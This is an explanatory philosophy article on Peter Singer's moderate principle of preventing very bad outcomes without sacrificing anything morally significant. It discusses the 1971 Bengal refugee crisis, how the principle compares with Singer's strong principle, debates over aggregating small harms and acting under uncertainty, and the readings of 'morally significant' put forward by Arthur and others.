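# Singer's Moderate Principle: Preventing Very Bad Outcomes Without Sacrificing Anything Morally Significant

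## What does the moderate principle say, and why did Singer propose it?

The moderate principle is that if "it is in our power to prevent something very bad from happening", and we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything morally significant", then "we ought, morally, to do it" (Singer, 1972). The Australian philosopher Peter Singer proposed it in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay about famine relief that soon became a staple of ethics courses.

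In 1972 Singer stated the principle and then illustrated it with a two-sentence example. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death "would presumably be a very bad thing". Later, in *Rich and Poor*, a chapter of his textbook *Practical Ethics*, he starts from the judgment that the rescuer ought to act and then looks for a principle that would support it. In that version the pond is on the way to a lecture, which the rescuer must cancel or delay. In other versions the rescuer ruins an expensive pair of shoes. David Edmonds published a book about the example in 2025, and even Neri, in a hostile review titled *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, called it "the biography of an idea".

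### The emergency behind the essay

Singer was writing in November 1971, as a young lecturer at Oxford. According to Devpolicy's *Peter Singer's effective altruism* (2016), a cyclone had killed half a million people in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in 1970, and the war of 1971 drove nearly ten million from their homes. Singer counted at least nine million destitute refugees, most of whom had spent more than six months in camps in India. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but aid from all sources had reached only about £65 million, roughly a seventh of that. Britain had given £14.75 million, which Singer compared with the £275 million it had already spent developing the Concorde airliner. Without far more aid, he expected India either to let refugees starve or to divert money from its own development, which would leave more Indians hungry later.

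Before the essay appeared, India went to war so that the refugees could go home. Singer added a footnote about the war but did not change his argument, because it did not depend on the situation in Bengal. That emergency was unusual only in its size, and people elsewhere were dying of malnutrition without any special emergency.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a book that reprints the essay with a new preface, Singer (2016) recalled how he came to write it. For twenty-five years moral philosophers had concentrated on the meanings of words such as "good" and "ought", assuming that this work had no bearing on how anyone should live. Then a new journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, began inviting papers on public questions. Singer and his wife were already giving 10 percent of their income to the charity Oxfam, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin encouraged him to submit something. The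 essay had a practical aim from the start, and near its end Singer told his fellow philosophers that taking the conclusion seriously "means acting upon it".

### Two principles

Singer first wrote that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. This is the strong principle. He then remarked that he could qualify it as far as Bengal was concerned, and the qualified version is the moderate principle.

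| | The harm we can prevent | What we must not have to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong principle | something bad | anything of comparable moral importance |
| Moderate principle | something very bad | anything morally significant |

Both changes make the principle easier to accept. Replacing "bad" with "very bad" means that fewer harms create a duty to help. A stranger's mild headache, for example, is bad but hardly very bad. Replacing "of comparable moral importance" with "morally significant" means that more sacrifices excuse a person from helping. Suppose a rescuer could save the child only by losing a finger. A finger matters much less than a child's life, so under the strong principle the rescuer must accept the loss. But losing a finger is surely morally significant, so the moderate principle does not require it.

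Anyone who accepts the strong principle must also accept the moderate one. Suppose someone can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. What is very bad is also bad, and a morally insignificant sacrifice can hardly be comparable in importance to a very bad outcome, so the strong principle already requires that person to act. The finger case shows that someone can accept the moderate principle without accepting the strong one.

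Singer wrote that a person sacrifices something of comparable moral importance by causing something else comparably bad to happen, by "doing something that is wrong in itself", or by failing to promote a moral good about as important as the harm to be prevented. Because he listed wrongful acts separately, his definition leaves room for people who think that nobody may steal or kill even to bring about a better result. Failing to promote a good can also count as a sacrifice, although in the original text Singer said that the principle requires us only to prevent bad things, "and not to promote what is good". (Two later reprints, including the 2016 book, lack the word "not", which reverses the meaning. This looks like a printing error, because "only" has no purpose without "not".) He gave no similar explanation of "morally significant", and much of the later dispute is about what that phrase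 means.

The difference in structure is easier to see in symbols, where *H* stands for the badness of the harm and *C* for the moral weight of what the helper would give up.

- Moderate principle: if *H* is at least *h*, and *C* is below *c*, the helper ought to act. The thresholds *h* and *c* stay the same from case to case.
- Strong principle: if the harm is bad at all, and *C* is not comparable to *H*, the helper ought to act. The acceptable cost rises and falls with the harm.

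Suppose harms and costs are measured on an invented scale from 0 to 100, with the threshold for a very bad harm, *h*, at 50 and the threshold for a morally significant cost, *c*, at 5. A cost counts as comparable once it equals the harm. If a child's death is 100 and muddy clothes are 1, both principles require the rescue. If the cost rises to 30, perhaps a lasting injury, only the strong principle does. Only the strong principle requires helping, too, if the cost stays at 1 but the harm falls to 10, a stranger's spoiled afternoon. A larger harm does not raise *c*, so if the moderate principle does not oblige someone to bear a cost of 30 to save one child, it does not oblige them to bear it to save a thousand. Singer attached no numbers to either principle, and wrongful acts fit badly on a scale like this, so the figures only illustrate the structure.

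Both principles are also "if" statements. They identify cases in which people have a duty, but leave open what people owe when the cost is higher. Someone can accept the moderate principle and believe in further duties, as Singer did.

### The argument for giving

With the moderate principle as a premise, the case for famine relief runs as follows.

1. It is very bad when people suffer or die because they have too little to eat, nowhere to live or no medical treatment.
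2. Affluent people can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money to relief organizations.
3. They could find some of that money by giving up purchases of no moral significance, such as new clothes bought only to look well dressed.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
5. Therefore affluent people ought to give this money away, and it is wrong for them not to.

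Singer himself assumed only that such suffering and death are bad. The moderate principle applies only to very bad things, so the argument needs the stronger premise that they are very bad. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, a study guide from an online textbook on utilitarianism, states the premise in that form and calls the moderate principle the "rescue principle". Few people who grant that death by starvation is bad will deny that it is very bad.

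Whether donations prevent deaths is a question of fact, and Singer answered two doubts about it. Some people worried that private giving lets governments escape their responsibility to help. He replied that a government is more likely to take an absence of gifts as a sign that its citizens do not care. Others thought that relief only postpones starvation while populations keep growing. Singer argued that, if so, people should support population control, so they still have an obligation to do something.

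The principle applies to Bengal as well as to the pond because it takes no account of how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer said that distance may affect how well we can judge what someone needs, but that relief workers on the spot had largely removed that obstacle. On numbers, he asked whether a passer-by would owe the child any less because other people stood around the pond doing nothing. He also rejected the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in similar circumstances gave that amount. The conclusion would follow if everyone did give £5, but since they do not, a person who gives more prevents more suffering.

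None of the four premises requires utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences for well-being. Singer is a utilitarian, but a person can accept all four while believing that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, that justice matters apart from welfare, or that nobody has a duty to make happy people happier. In a postscript to a later reprint, Singer said he had wanted an argument for anyone who accepted its starting points. For the same reason, he offered no theory of what is morally significant and let readers supply their own "within limits".

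### Why Singer used a principle weaker than his own

Singer called the strong principle correct. He said he proposed the moderate one only to show that even a "surely undeniable" principle requires a great change in how we live. A reader who rejects the strong principle as too demanding should find the moderate one more demanding than expected.

Singer thought that the strong principle seems to require giving to the level of marginal utility, the point at which giving more would cause the giver and the giver's dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. That would leave a donor in very nearly the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. He allowed that the moderate principle may not require this, since one might hold that reducing a family to that level is itself significantly bad. He did not pursue the point, because he saw no good reason to prefer the moderate version. Even so,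 he thought people who followed it would give away enough that the consumer society "would slow down and perhaps disappear entirely".

Singer moves between the moderate and strong principles, and they support different conclusions. The duty to give up unneeded clothes follows from the moderate principle. His statement that, as the world stands, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering depends on the strong principle, which uses the test of comparable importance. Finding a general duty of full-time relief work absurd is therefore not, by itself, an objection to the moderate principle.

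The strategy is risky because "morally significant" has to be broad enough that the principle seems undeniable, but narrow enough to exclude a good deal of ordinary spending. A reader who counts being fashionably dressed as significant can accept the principle and change very little. In the postscript, Singer called it the "weak principle" and conceded that it is too weak.

His wording also changes. When he restates the moderate principle after discussing distance and numbers, the condition is that helping must not sacrifice "anything else morally significant". The added "else" seems harmless, because it acknowledges that the harm is morally significant too and separates the cost from it. A few pages later he drops "very" and writes that the moderate version requires us to prevent "bad occurrences" unless we would have to sacrifice something morally significant. Taken literally, this removes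 the threshold for harm, so even small harms would create duties whenever the cost was morally insignificant. It is more likely shorthand, because he presents it as the version he had already given, and his subject, starvation, is very bad anyway.

*Rich and Poor* makes a substantive change to the principle by combining "very bad" with "comparable moral significance". The harm must reach a fixed threshold, but the limit on what we must sacrifice rises with the harm we can prevent. Under this version, a rescuer would still have to give up the finger.

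### Duty and charity

A duty of beneficence is a duty to act for the good of others. An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Most people treat giving to famine relief as supererogatory, since they praise donors but don't condemn people who give nothing. If Singer's argument is sound, they are wrong about at least some giving. Someone who buys a new coat for its looks, when the old one is warm enough, could have used the money to keep another person from starving without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer's argument implies that this person had a duty to give the money, so it would be wrong to call the gift generous.

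The claim is about where the line between duty and charity falls. Singer did not deny that such a line exists, and he suggested that making other people as happy as possible might count as charity rather than duty, good to do but optional.

Singer also considered why most societies draw the line between duty and charity elsewhere. The philosopher J. O. Urmson had proposed that duties exist to prohibit conduct that would make life together intolerable. Murder and theft threaten a society from within, but indifference to foreigners does not. Singer accepted that this might explain the common view but denied that it justified it. A related argument holds that a moral code must not demand too much of ordinary people, because if they are told both to refrain from murder and to give away everything they do not really need, they may do neither. Singer answered that what people are willing to do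 depends heavily on what those around them expect, and that an end to widespread starvation would be worth the risk. He added that the argument concerns only what we should require of others, not what we ourselves ought to do.

He attributed that argument to Urmson and to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered a rich man who lives plainly and spends his income on public beneficence. We praise such conduct without saying that everyone who could do the same has a duty to, yet Sidgwick thought it would be an "immoral paradox" for a moral person to say that something is the best thing he could do but not his duty. Sidgwick resolved this by distinguishing what a person ought to do from what others should blame him for not doing, and accepting a laxer standard for blame. Singer takes much the same position in *Rich and Poor*. He writes that people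 who give $1,000 a year perhaps ought to give $5,000, but that blaming them could be counterproductive.

Sidgwick also described a duty that looks like an ancestor of the moderate principle. He wrote that we owe everyone any help we can give through a sacrifice "small in comparison with the service", and that the more urgent their needs, the more clearly we recognize a duty to relieve them out of what we have to spare. Unlike the moderate principle, this test weighs the sacrifice against the benefit, as the strong principle does, and sets no fixed limit on the sacrifice. But it demands much less than the strong principle, because it requires only sacrifices that are small beside the benefit, while the strong principle requires any sacrifice that falls short of comparable importance. Sidgwick reported this duty as a "lower and narrower estimate", current in common opinion, of what we owe to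 people in general, and not as his own considered view. He contrasted it with the utilitarian doctrine that each of us should count anyone else's happiness as equal in importance to our own.

He saw that even the narrower duty might demand a great deal. Many people, he wrote, were asking whether they should give up all superfluous indulgences until they had removed whatever misery money could remove, and he called this "a serious practical perplexity to most moral persons at the present day". He thought common sense could not settle the question without working out the economic effects of trying to provide a sufficient income for everyone in need, and he doubted that anyone could derive a precise rule for the extent of the duty from common opinion.

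## What makes an outcome "very bad"?

The words "something very bad" set a minimum severity for the harm. Death, starvation, severe pain and lifelong disability easily qualify. A cold or a dull weekend is not bad enough, so the moderate principle creates no duty to prevent one, even when doing so would require no sacrifice.

The principle does not require people to create extra happiness, because Singer asked them only to prevent what is bad. Some cases, such as illiteracy, are harder to classify. A child who never learns to read misses something good, but most people would call this a deprivation, and therefore bad. Distinguishing a deprivation from a missed pleasure requires some view of what a decent life contains, which Singer did not offer.

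Singer did not say how bad an outcome must be to count as "very bad". The ordinary duty of rescue has a similar threshold, which David Miller's *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* describes as a duty to save people from death or serious harm at relatively small sacrifice. Starvation is well past any plausible threshold, so the vagueness does not weaken Singer's argument about Bengal. It matters for a broken leg or a month of hunger, and it matters more when a great many people each suffer a little.

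### Can many small harms add up?

Suppose someone can spare a million strangers a mild headache by pressing a button. If an outcome must be very bad for at least one person to fall under the principle (the per-person reading), the principle creates no duty to press it. If the badness of the whole outcome counts (the total reading), a million headaches may well qualify. Singer's wording allows both readings, because he wrote of "something very bad" happening and did not add "to someone". He also listed pollution among the major evils, and pollution often does a little harm to each of a great many people. His main examples, drowning and starvation, fit both readings because they are very bad for every victim.

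The standard test case compares headaches with a life. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines a health manager who can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or spare some number of people a mild headache for a day. Would a large enough number of headaches take priority over the life? Would a large enough number of cases of paraplegia? Utilitarians answer yes to both, because they think enough smaller losses outweigh one larger loss. Someone who always gives priority to the worst-off person answers no to both. Voorhoeve answers yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as did 63.9 percent of the 532 people who took an online survey. Another 31.2 percent answered no to both, and 4.1 percent gave the utilitarian answers. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns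 that the survey probably attracted people who already cared about the question.

Philosophers call the majority view limited aggregation, which holds that we may add up smaller harms against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in size. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, names T. M. Scanlon, Frances Kamm, Larry Temkin and Voorhoeve among its defenders. Scanlon held that numbers matter when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities leaves some gains and losses out of a decision when other people have much more at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a procedure. Everyone who stands to lose has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more help would benefit them and the worse off they would otherwise be. The decision-maker discards any claim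 that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total of the remaining claims, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak by asking whether the person who holds the claim could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's. A man may spend his own resources on preventing his paraplegia when he could have cured a stranger's terminal illness, but he may not let the stranger die to cure his headache. Steuwer adds, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, that headache sufferers who could not permissibly have put their own relief first have no complaint against a third party who saves the life. Singer could hardly use this defence, because in his postscript he denied that we may give our own interests more weight simply because they are ours. Without such a permission, even paraplegia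 fails Voorhoeve's test.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, used a chain of small steps to argue that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to a mutilation that, if enough people suffered it, would be worse than one death. The conclusion follows if "worse than" is transitive. Norcross also pointed out that raising a speed limit sometimes seems to be an improvement, even though it makes driving more convenient for many people at the expense of a few lives. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reached the same result through risk. It is better for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death than for all of them to have a day-long headache. But one certain death is better than that risk, which would kill five of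 them on average.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Saving the Many or the Few* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between saving one person from intense pain, many from moderate pain, or far more from mild pain. Limited aggregation favours the moderate group over the one person and the mild group over the moderate group, but also the one person over the mild group, so every option loses to another. Tomlin thinks defenders have a convincing reply when the question is whom to save. Which claims count depends on which claims compete, so even if we ought to choose A over B and B over C, there is no reason to expect that we ought to choose A over C. That reply is much harder to make for a theory about which outcomes are worse. Temkin holds such a theory and is prepared to consider that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Dorsey (2009) also defends a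 ranking of values on which no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. The moderate principle is about bad outcomes, so a reader who uses limited aggregation to deny that many headaches add up to a very bad outcome needs the harder claim about value. Even that would not be enough, because an outcome can be less bad than a death and still be very bad, as losing a leg is.

Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members face different harms, as people in real disasters do. One group contains a dying person and the other contains ten people facing severe impairment. Limited aggregation favours the ten. Ten people facing mild impairment then join each group. Mild impairment is close enough to severe impairment to count against it, but too far from death to count against that. If we compare each claim with the strongest claim in the other group, the ten who joined the dying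 person count and the other ten do not, although all twenty face the same harm. If we instead compare every claim with the strongest claim overall, adding a dying person to a large group of people facing mild impairment can disqualify the claims of everyone else in that group and leave it with a weaker case than before. Steuwer proposes matching claims one against another, starting with the strongest, and letting anyone with a strong claim veto the counting of trivial claims that would prevent their rescue.

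Most of this dispute does not affect the moderate principle. The principle never requires anyone to let a person die to prevent any number of headaches, because a life is morally significant on any reading. The intuition behind limited aggregation is therefore no objection to the total reading. A duty to prevent a million headaches seems reasonable if it only takes pressing a button. However, the total reading makes the principle broader and easier to dispute, since people could then have a duty to make small sacrifices wherever a minor nuisance affected enough strangers. The per-person reading is the safer premise, and someone who adopts it can still accept a separate duty to reduce pollution.

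### What if the help might not work?

Someone standing at the pond can see that wading in will very probably save the child, but a donor has to rely on other people's estimates, and a single gift may have a poor chance of saving a life. In his 2016 preface, Singer cited estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which at the time put the cost of providing and delivering a bednet against malaria at no more than $7.50, but the cost of each life saved at $3,340, because most nets do not save a life. Those figures imply one life saved for about every 445 nets, or roughly a 0.2 percent chance for a single net.

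Read literally, "in our power to prevent" covers pulling a child from a pond but not donating a bed net, which may not prevent a death. That reading would excuse too much. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* gives the example of a passer-by who cannot tell whether a child is drowning or playing, and who may still have to wade in. A low chance of success seems to excuse a rescuer only when there is also another reason not to act. In a case from The Philosophers' Magazine, a swimmer with a one-in-ten chance of saving a child has a good excuse for staying ashore, but the swimmer also has only a one-in-five chance of surviving.

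The usual way to handle uncertainty is to use expected harm, which is the badness of a harm multiplied by the probability that the act will prevent it. Suppose, as before, that a child's death has a badness of 100 and the threshold for a very bad harm is 50. A single net then prevents an expected harm of about 0.2, too little to create a duty. A gift of $1,670 prevents an expected harm of 50, which just meets the threshold, so a donor would have a duty when considering the whole sum but not when considering one net at a time. A passer-by with a 40 percent chance of saving the drowning child would prevent an expected harm of only 40, and so would have no duty even to get muddy.

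It makes more sense to judge severity by what the victim would suffer if the harm came about, and to consider probability separately. Death from malaria is very bad, so the net qualifies. But then the principle must exclude negligible chances, or people would have to make any morally insignificant sacrifice for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life. The strong principle adapts easily because the sacrifice it requires can shrink along with the expected harm, whereas the moderate principle sets a fixed limit on sacrifice. Defenders of the moderate principle could add a minimum probability, though any figure would look arbitrary. Or they could ask, as in the study guide, whether the chance is high enough relative to the sacrifice, but that brings back the weighing of sacrifices against benefits that the moderate principle avoids. Singer's postscript gives only a loose standard, that we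 need not give aid unless it is "likely to be effective" in reducing starvation or malnutrition.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives a reason for not discounting severity by probability. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of New York's eight million people to die, and we can save either those 800 or one named Californian. Each New Yorker faces a one-in-ten-thousand risk. If we discount their claims by that risk, each is too small to count beside certain death, and we should save the Californian. Francis calls that conclusion "surely false". Bednets have the same structure, since nobody can name the child whom a batch of 445 nets will save. Francis would also protect eight million people from a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all of them die, rather than save a hundred people from certain death, because the first option saves 800 lives on average. Preparing for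 pandemics or nuclear war looks more like this second case.

Even a small gift to a large fund can prevent something very bad. On Singer's 1971 figures, £464 million for nine million refugees comes to about £52 each for a year, so £5 would support one person for about five weeks. Five weeks without food or shelter is very bad, however small a part of the emergency it is. Suppose instead that the fund buys grain only in loads of £10,000. Most £5 gifts would then change nothing, but one in 2,000 would complete a load and feed 2,000 people for five weeks. The expected benefit is the same, so how a charity buys grain should make no difference to what a donor owes.

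The estimates may be wrong, and giving may do harm. Jonah Sinick argued in *Some reservations about Singer’s child-in-the-pond argument* that GiveWell's figure was too favourable, partly because researchers tend to run trials where conditions are most promising and partly because an extra donation usually does less good than the average one. Leif Wenar objected that every donation carries some risk of harming people in extreme poverty, an objection that Theron Pummer takes up in *Risky Giving*. This bears on the other half of the principle, because harm to a poor person is surely a morally significant cost. Anyone who counts a small chance of saving a life as a reason to give must also count a small chance of doing harm. Almost every gift then risks a morally significant cost, and the donor has to weigh that risk against the chance of saving a life.

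### Whose harm counts, and what kind?

Singer's premise is about human suffering and death, but the phrase "something very bad" restricts neither the victim nor the kind of harm. He treated natural and human-caused emergencies alike, so suffering caused by injustice certainly counts. It is an open question whether injustice also counts apart from the suffering it causes. Suppose officials secretly discard thousands of votes in an election their candidate would have won anyway. Someone who thinks only well-being matters may find nothing very bad here, while someone who thinks the act gravely wrongs the voters will conclude that a witness who could safely stop it with a phone call ought to do so. Singer held that having to do something wrong can excuse a person from helping, but he did not say whether we must prevent other people's wrongful acts.

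The essay does not mention animals either. Singer and his wife had recently become vegetarian when he wrote it, after learning how animals are treated before slaughter, and he published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. If severe animal suffering is very bad, the moderate principle requires us to prevent it whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, but a reader can accept the principle and deny that such suffering is very bad, and so owe animals nothing under it. The study guide objects to theories based on mutual benefit because they exclude animals and future generations, who cannot return a favour, from the moral community.

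The text is more definite about future people. Singer advises supporting population control if relief only postpones starvation, which assumes that a famine years away is worth preventing now. In the postscript he saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that take no steps to slow population growth. These passages also bear on the per-person reading. Slower population growth prevents famine partly because some of the people who would have starved are never born, and nobody can point to a child whom the policy rescued. Singer evidently thought that this still counts as preventing something very bad. He did not imply a duty to create happy people, since that would promote a good rather than prevent something bad.

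On any reading, the qualifier "very bad" limits the kinds of harm that create a duty, but not the number of such harms. In 2016 Singer estimated that extreme poverty causes more than six million premature deaths a year. A donor who has helped prevent one of those deaths faces another that is just as bad, so any limit on how much the principle requires has to come from what counts as a morally significant sacrifice.

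## What counts as "morally significant"?

Singer never defined "morally significant", the phrase that determines which sacrifices release someone from the duty to help. Two people can therefore accept the moderate principle and still disagree about much of what it requires. If one thinks a night at the opera matters morally and the other does not, the first may buy a ticket, but the second must give the money away.

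Singer deliberately left "morally significant" undefined. Robson (2012), in *What We Owe the Global Poor*, quotes Singer's explanation in *Practical Ethics* that he left moral significance "unexamined" to show that his argument did not depend on any particular values. In the 1977 postscript to his essay, Singer wrote that defining the notion would take a complete ethical theory.

Without a definition, readers can take the phrase in at least three ways.

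- On the any-weight reading, a sacrifice is morally significant if it counts morally at all, however little.
- On the importance reading, a sacrifice is morally significant only if what is lost is weighty and not trivial.
- On the own-standards reading, a sacrifice is morally significant if the person making it sincerely judges it so.

The table applies these readings to six things someone might have to give up to save a life. If a loss is morally significant, the moderate principle does not require the helper to accept it. The entries in the last column are guesses about what most people would say.

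| What the helper would lose | Any-weight reading | Importance reading | Own-standards reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clothes | Significant | Not significant | Significant to almost nobody |
| An expensive suit | Significant | Not significant, unless replacing it would cause hardship | Significant to people who sincerely think that dress matters morally |
| One concert | Significant | Not significant | Significant to some music lovers |
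| A hobby | Significant | Significant if much of the person's life depends on it | Significant to most devoted hobbyists |
| A child's education | Significant | Significant | Significant to nearly everyone |
| A career | Significant | Significant | Significant to nearly everyone |

### Arthur's objection

In "Rights and the Duty to Bring Aid" (1977), the American philosopher John Arthur attacked Singer's undefined phrase "morally significant." Singer's postscript replies to this article, and Mitchell (2007) describes the article in detail in *World Poverty and Moral Obligations*. Arthur agreed that suffering and death from hunger are bad. He thought a philosopher could support a moral principle either by deriving it from a general theory or by showing that it underlies particular judgments people already accept. Singer seemed to be doing the second, so Arthur tested the principle against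 ordinary moral thinking.

Arthur argued that some people may think being well dressed has moral importance, and for them muddy clothes are a morally significant sacrifice. To defend their view, he imagined that we could remove all the unhappiness and embarrassment that poor dress causes in the world by making a trivial sacrifice. He thought it would be good to do so, and "perhaps even wrong not to". He reasoned that poor dress therefore has some moral importance, and that if it does, so do a great many other things. Any loss of something valuable, or any fall in the helper's happiness, would then defeat the duty to help. He concluded that the principle "does not generally establish a duty to provide aid to starving people".

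This argument relies on the any-weight reading. On that reading, a passer-by at the pond could cite the mud, the cold water or the lost five minutes, and the principle would not require the rescue. It would apply only where helping involves no sacrifice at all, as when someone with an idle hand could save a life by pressing a button. Hardly anyone would deny such a principle, but it would place almost no limits on how affluent people spend their money, since nearly every purchase gives the buyer some pleasure. Oddly, the moderate principle would also require less of utilitarians, who think that every pleasure counts morally, than of someone who thinks that fashion counts for nothing.

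Arthur's example shows only that embarrassment about clothes has some moral weight. The example involves the embarrassment of every badly dressed person in the world, and a total that large can matter a great deal even if each person's share is tiny. Someone who would press a button to spare a million strangers a headache each need not think one headache is important. So Arthur still needs a reason to think "significant" means "counts for something" rather than "counts for a lot".

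The study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* rejects the any-weight reading for this reason. It grants that all interests count for something, but takes Singer's word "significant" to separate weighty interests from relatively trivial ones. Singer's essay supports this reading. He calls muddy clothes "insignificant", though he surely knew that people mind getting muddy. He also uses "important" and "significant" as near equivalents when he says that clothes bought for their looks do not meet "any important need" and, in the next sentence, that giving them up would not sacrifice "anything significant".

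### How much must a loss matter?

The importance reading fits Singer's words best, but it needs a way to tell weighty losses from trivial ones. The study guide's clear cases are designer clothes, which seem fairly unimportant, and providing a good life for one's own child, which is obviously important. Other losses fall between these and are hard to classify, and the guide accepts that it will be just as hard to tell whether the principle requires people to bear them.

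The vagueness of "morally significant" does little to weaken the conclusion that affluent people ought to give something. Pomona College's *Singer's principle*, a set of class notes, records a student's objection that people disagree about what is morally important. The teacher replied that some cases are clear-cut, and that if there were enough of them, Singer could grant the objection and keep most of his argument. A few clear cases are enough to establish a duty to give, but not to settle how much, because people spend much of their money on things whose importance is debatable.

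Even the six losses in the table are less uniform than they look. Losing a suit that costs several thousand dollars to replace may be trivial for a rich owner, but for someone else the replacement costs as much as several months' rent. The significance of the loss depends on what the owner would have to go without. Some losses also come in degrees. A person who spends less on a hobby without giving it up loses only what the extra money added.

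The same goes for education. USU Philosophy's *More Singer, this time on giving to the poor* (2008) counts education as morally significant and infers that people may spend or save money for college. Singer comes close to agreeing in *The Life You Can Save* (2019). He ranks an "adequate education" for a donor's children as nearly as important as preventing malaria, so donors may stop giving before they would have to sacrifice it. This exemption covers only an adequate education. Parents who choose a good school over a famous and expensive one give up only the difference between the two, which may be small.

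Arthur supplied a more definite test. As Mitchell reports, he proposed that we ought to prevent an innocent person's death if we can do so "without sacrificing anything of substantial significance". A helper's physical needs take priority, including food, clothing, housing, health care and enough training to provide them. So do psychological needs, which Arthur identified by their effect on long-term happiness. Something has no substantial significance if going without it would not affect the helper's long-term happiness. Arthur accepted that keeping clothes clean fails this test. A single concert surely fails too, and a career usually passes. In a 1981 article he also counted the happiness of the helper's family, which would protect a child's education.

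Arthur's proposal is a version of the importance reading that adds a criterion. He expected that affluent people who applied it honestly would find that they should devote "a substantial part" of their time and resources to aid. His objection to the moderate principle was therefore mainly to its wording. He would have objected much less if Singer had written "substantially significant", although he would still have insisted that people may give extra weight to their own interests.

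His criterion implies that, of two equally wealthy people, the one who needs expensive things to be happy owes less than the one who is content with little. Arthur accepted this consequence, and Mitchell calls it disconcerting. Someone could avoid it by ignoring individual tastes and asking how much a thing contributes to a decent life for people in general. But then a season of concerts would have to count the same for a devoted listener as for someone who goes out of habit, which also seems wrong. Any workable version of the importance reading probably has to give some weight to what a thing means to the person who would lose it.

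### Holding people to their own standards

In his reply to Arthur, Singer again left each reader to judge what is morally significant instead of choosing a criterion himself. He thought most people would admit that they spend considerable sums on things that have no moral significance by their own standards, and that philosophers would too, at least when "off-guard". Anyone who admits this has a significant duty to help, whichever theory of moral significance is true, so Singer rejected Arthur's claim that the principle implies little or no duty.

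*The Life You Can Save* offers some evidence that people spend money on things that are not morally significant. One survey found that the average person in Britain had bought £200 worth of clothes they had never worn. A US government-funded study found that 14 percent of household garbage was good food, still in its packaging and not out of date. Americans buy billions of gallons of bottled water a year, at about $1.50 for a typical bottle, although tap water costs almost nothing in most places. It would be hard to argue that an unworn coat or an unopened packet of rice is morally significant. However, people usually discover this kind of waste afterwards. The buyer expected to wear the coat and may have sincerely thought that it mattered. The figures are better evidence that people can spare some money than that they recognise trivial purchases when they make them.

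Singer also conceded Arthur's point that people could hold that being fashionably dressed is morally significant "without being obviously irrational", and he called the principle too weak because it lets such people avoid the duty of benevolence too easily. Arthur's replacement has a similar weakness, because he said that whether something is of substantial significance is "a question between each of us and our conscience". In *Suffer the Little Children*, LaFollette and May (1996) observe that this leaves a subjective element nobody can eliminate, so some people may conclude that sending any money at all is too much to ask of them.

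Singer's tactic of letting readers supply their own account of moral significance does not depend on the own-standards reading, on which a person's sincere judgment makes a loss significant. Even if there is a correct answer, independent of anyone's opinion, about which losses matter morally, Singer can ask each reader to apply the principle using her best judgment of that answer. A reader who admits that her tenth pair of shoes is trivial then has to accept that she ought to give up buying them. Another reader who mistakenly thinks shoes important may have the same duty and fail to see it. On the own-standards reading, he would have no such duty. A miser who sincerely revered his bank balance would owe nothing, and a self-critical person would owe more than a complacent one merely for being self-critical. Singer let readers supply their own account only "within limits", which suggests that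 he did not accept that reading, though he never said where the limits were.

In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer changed the test to whether helping would mean sacrificing anything "nearly as important" as the bad thing it would prevent. He again kept the term vague on purpose and left readers to decide what is nearly as important as saving a life, adding, "I'll trust you to be honest with yourself about it." A comparison leaves readers much less discretion than a threshold does. A person can sincerely believe that fashionable shoes matter morally, but hardly anyone sincerely thinks they matter nearly as much as a child's life. Singer could therefore conclude that people do wrong when they spend their surplus on concerts, fashionable shoes or fine dining.

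*Rethinking Singer* (Luczak 2025) collects the versions of the argument that Singer has published. Only the 1972 essay uses "morally significant". *Practical Ethics* has used "comparable moral significance" since its first edition in 1979, and from 2009 the usual phrase is "nearly as important". In these later versions Singer still appeals to the reader's own judgment but drops the fixed threshold that had made the appeal risky.

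### Can beauty or style be morally significant?

All three readings concern how much a loss must matter, but the word "morally" may also limit the kind of loss that counts. A painting or a way of dressing can be valuable without any obvious connection to morality. If the principle protects only moral goods in a narrow sense, it doesn't protect these things, however valuable they are. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Samaritanism and Duties* lists something like this among three interpretations of Singer's sentence. On that interpretation, pursuing nonmoral projects instead of helping people in great need is wrong, just as it would be wrong to refuse to throw your new television in front of a runaway car to save a child. Concerts and hobbies would then be unprotected, as would a career in painting unless the painter's work also served some moral purpose.

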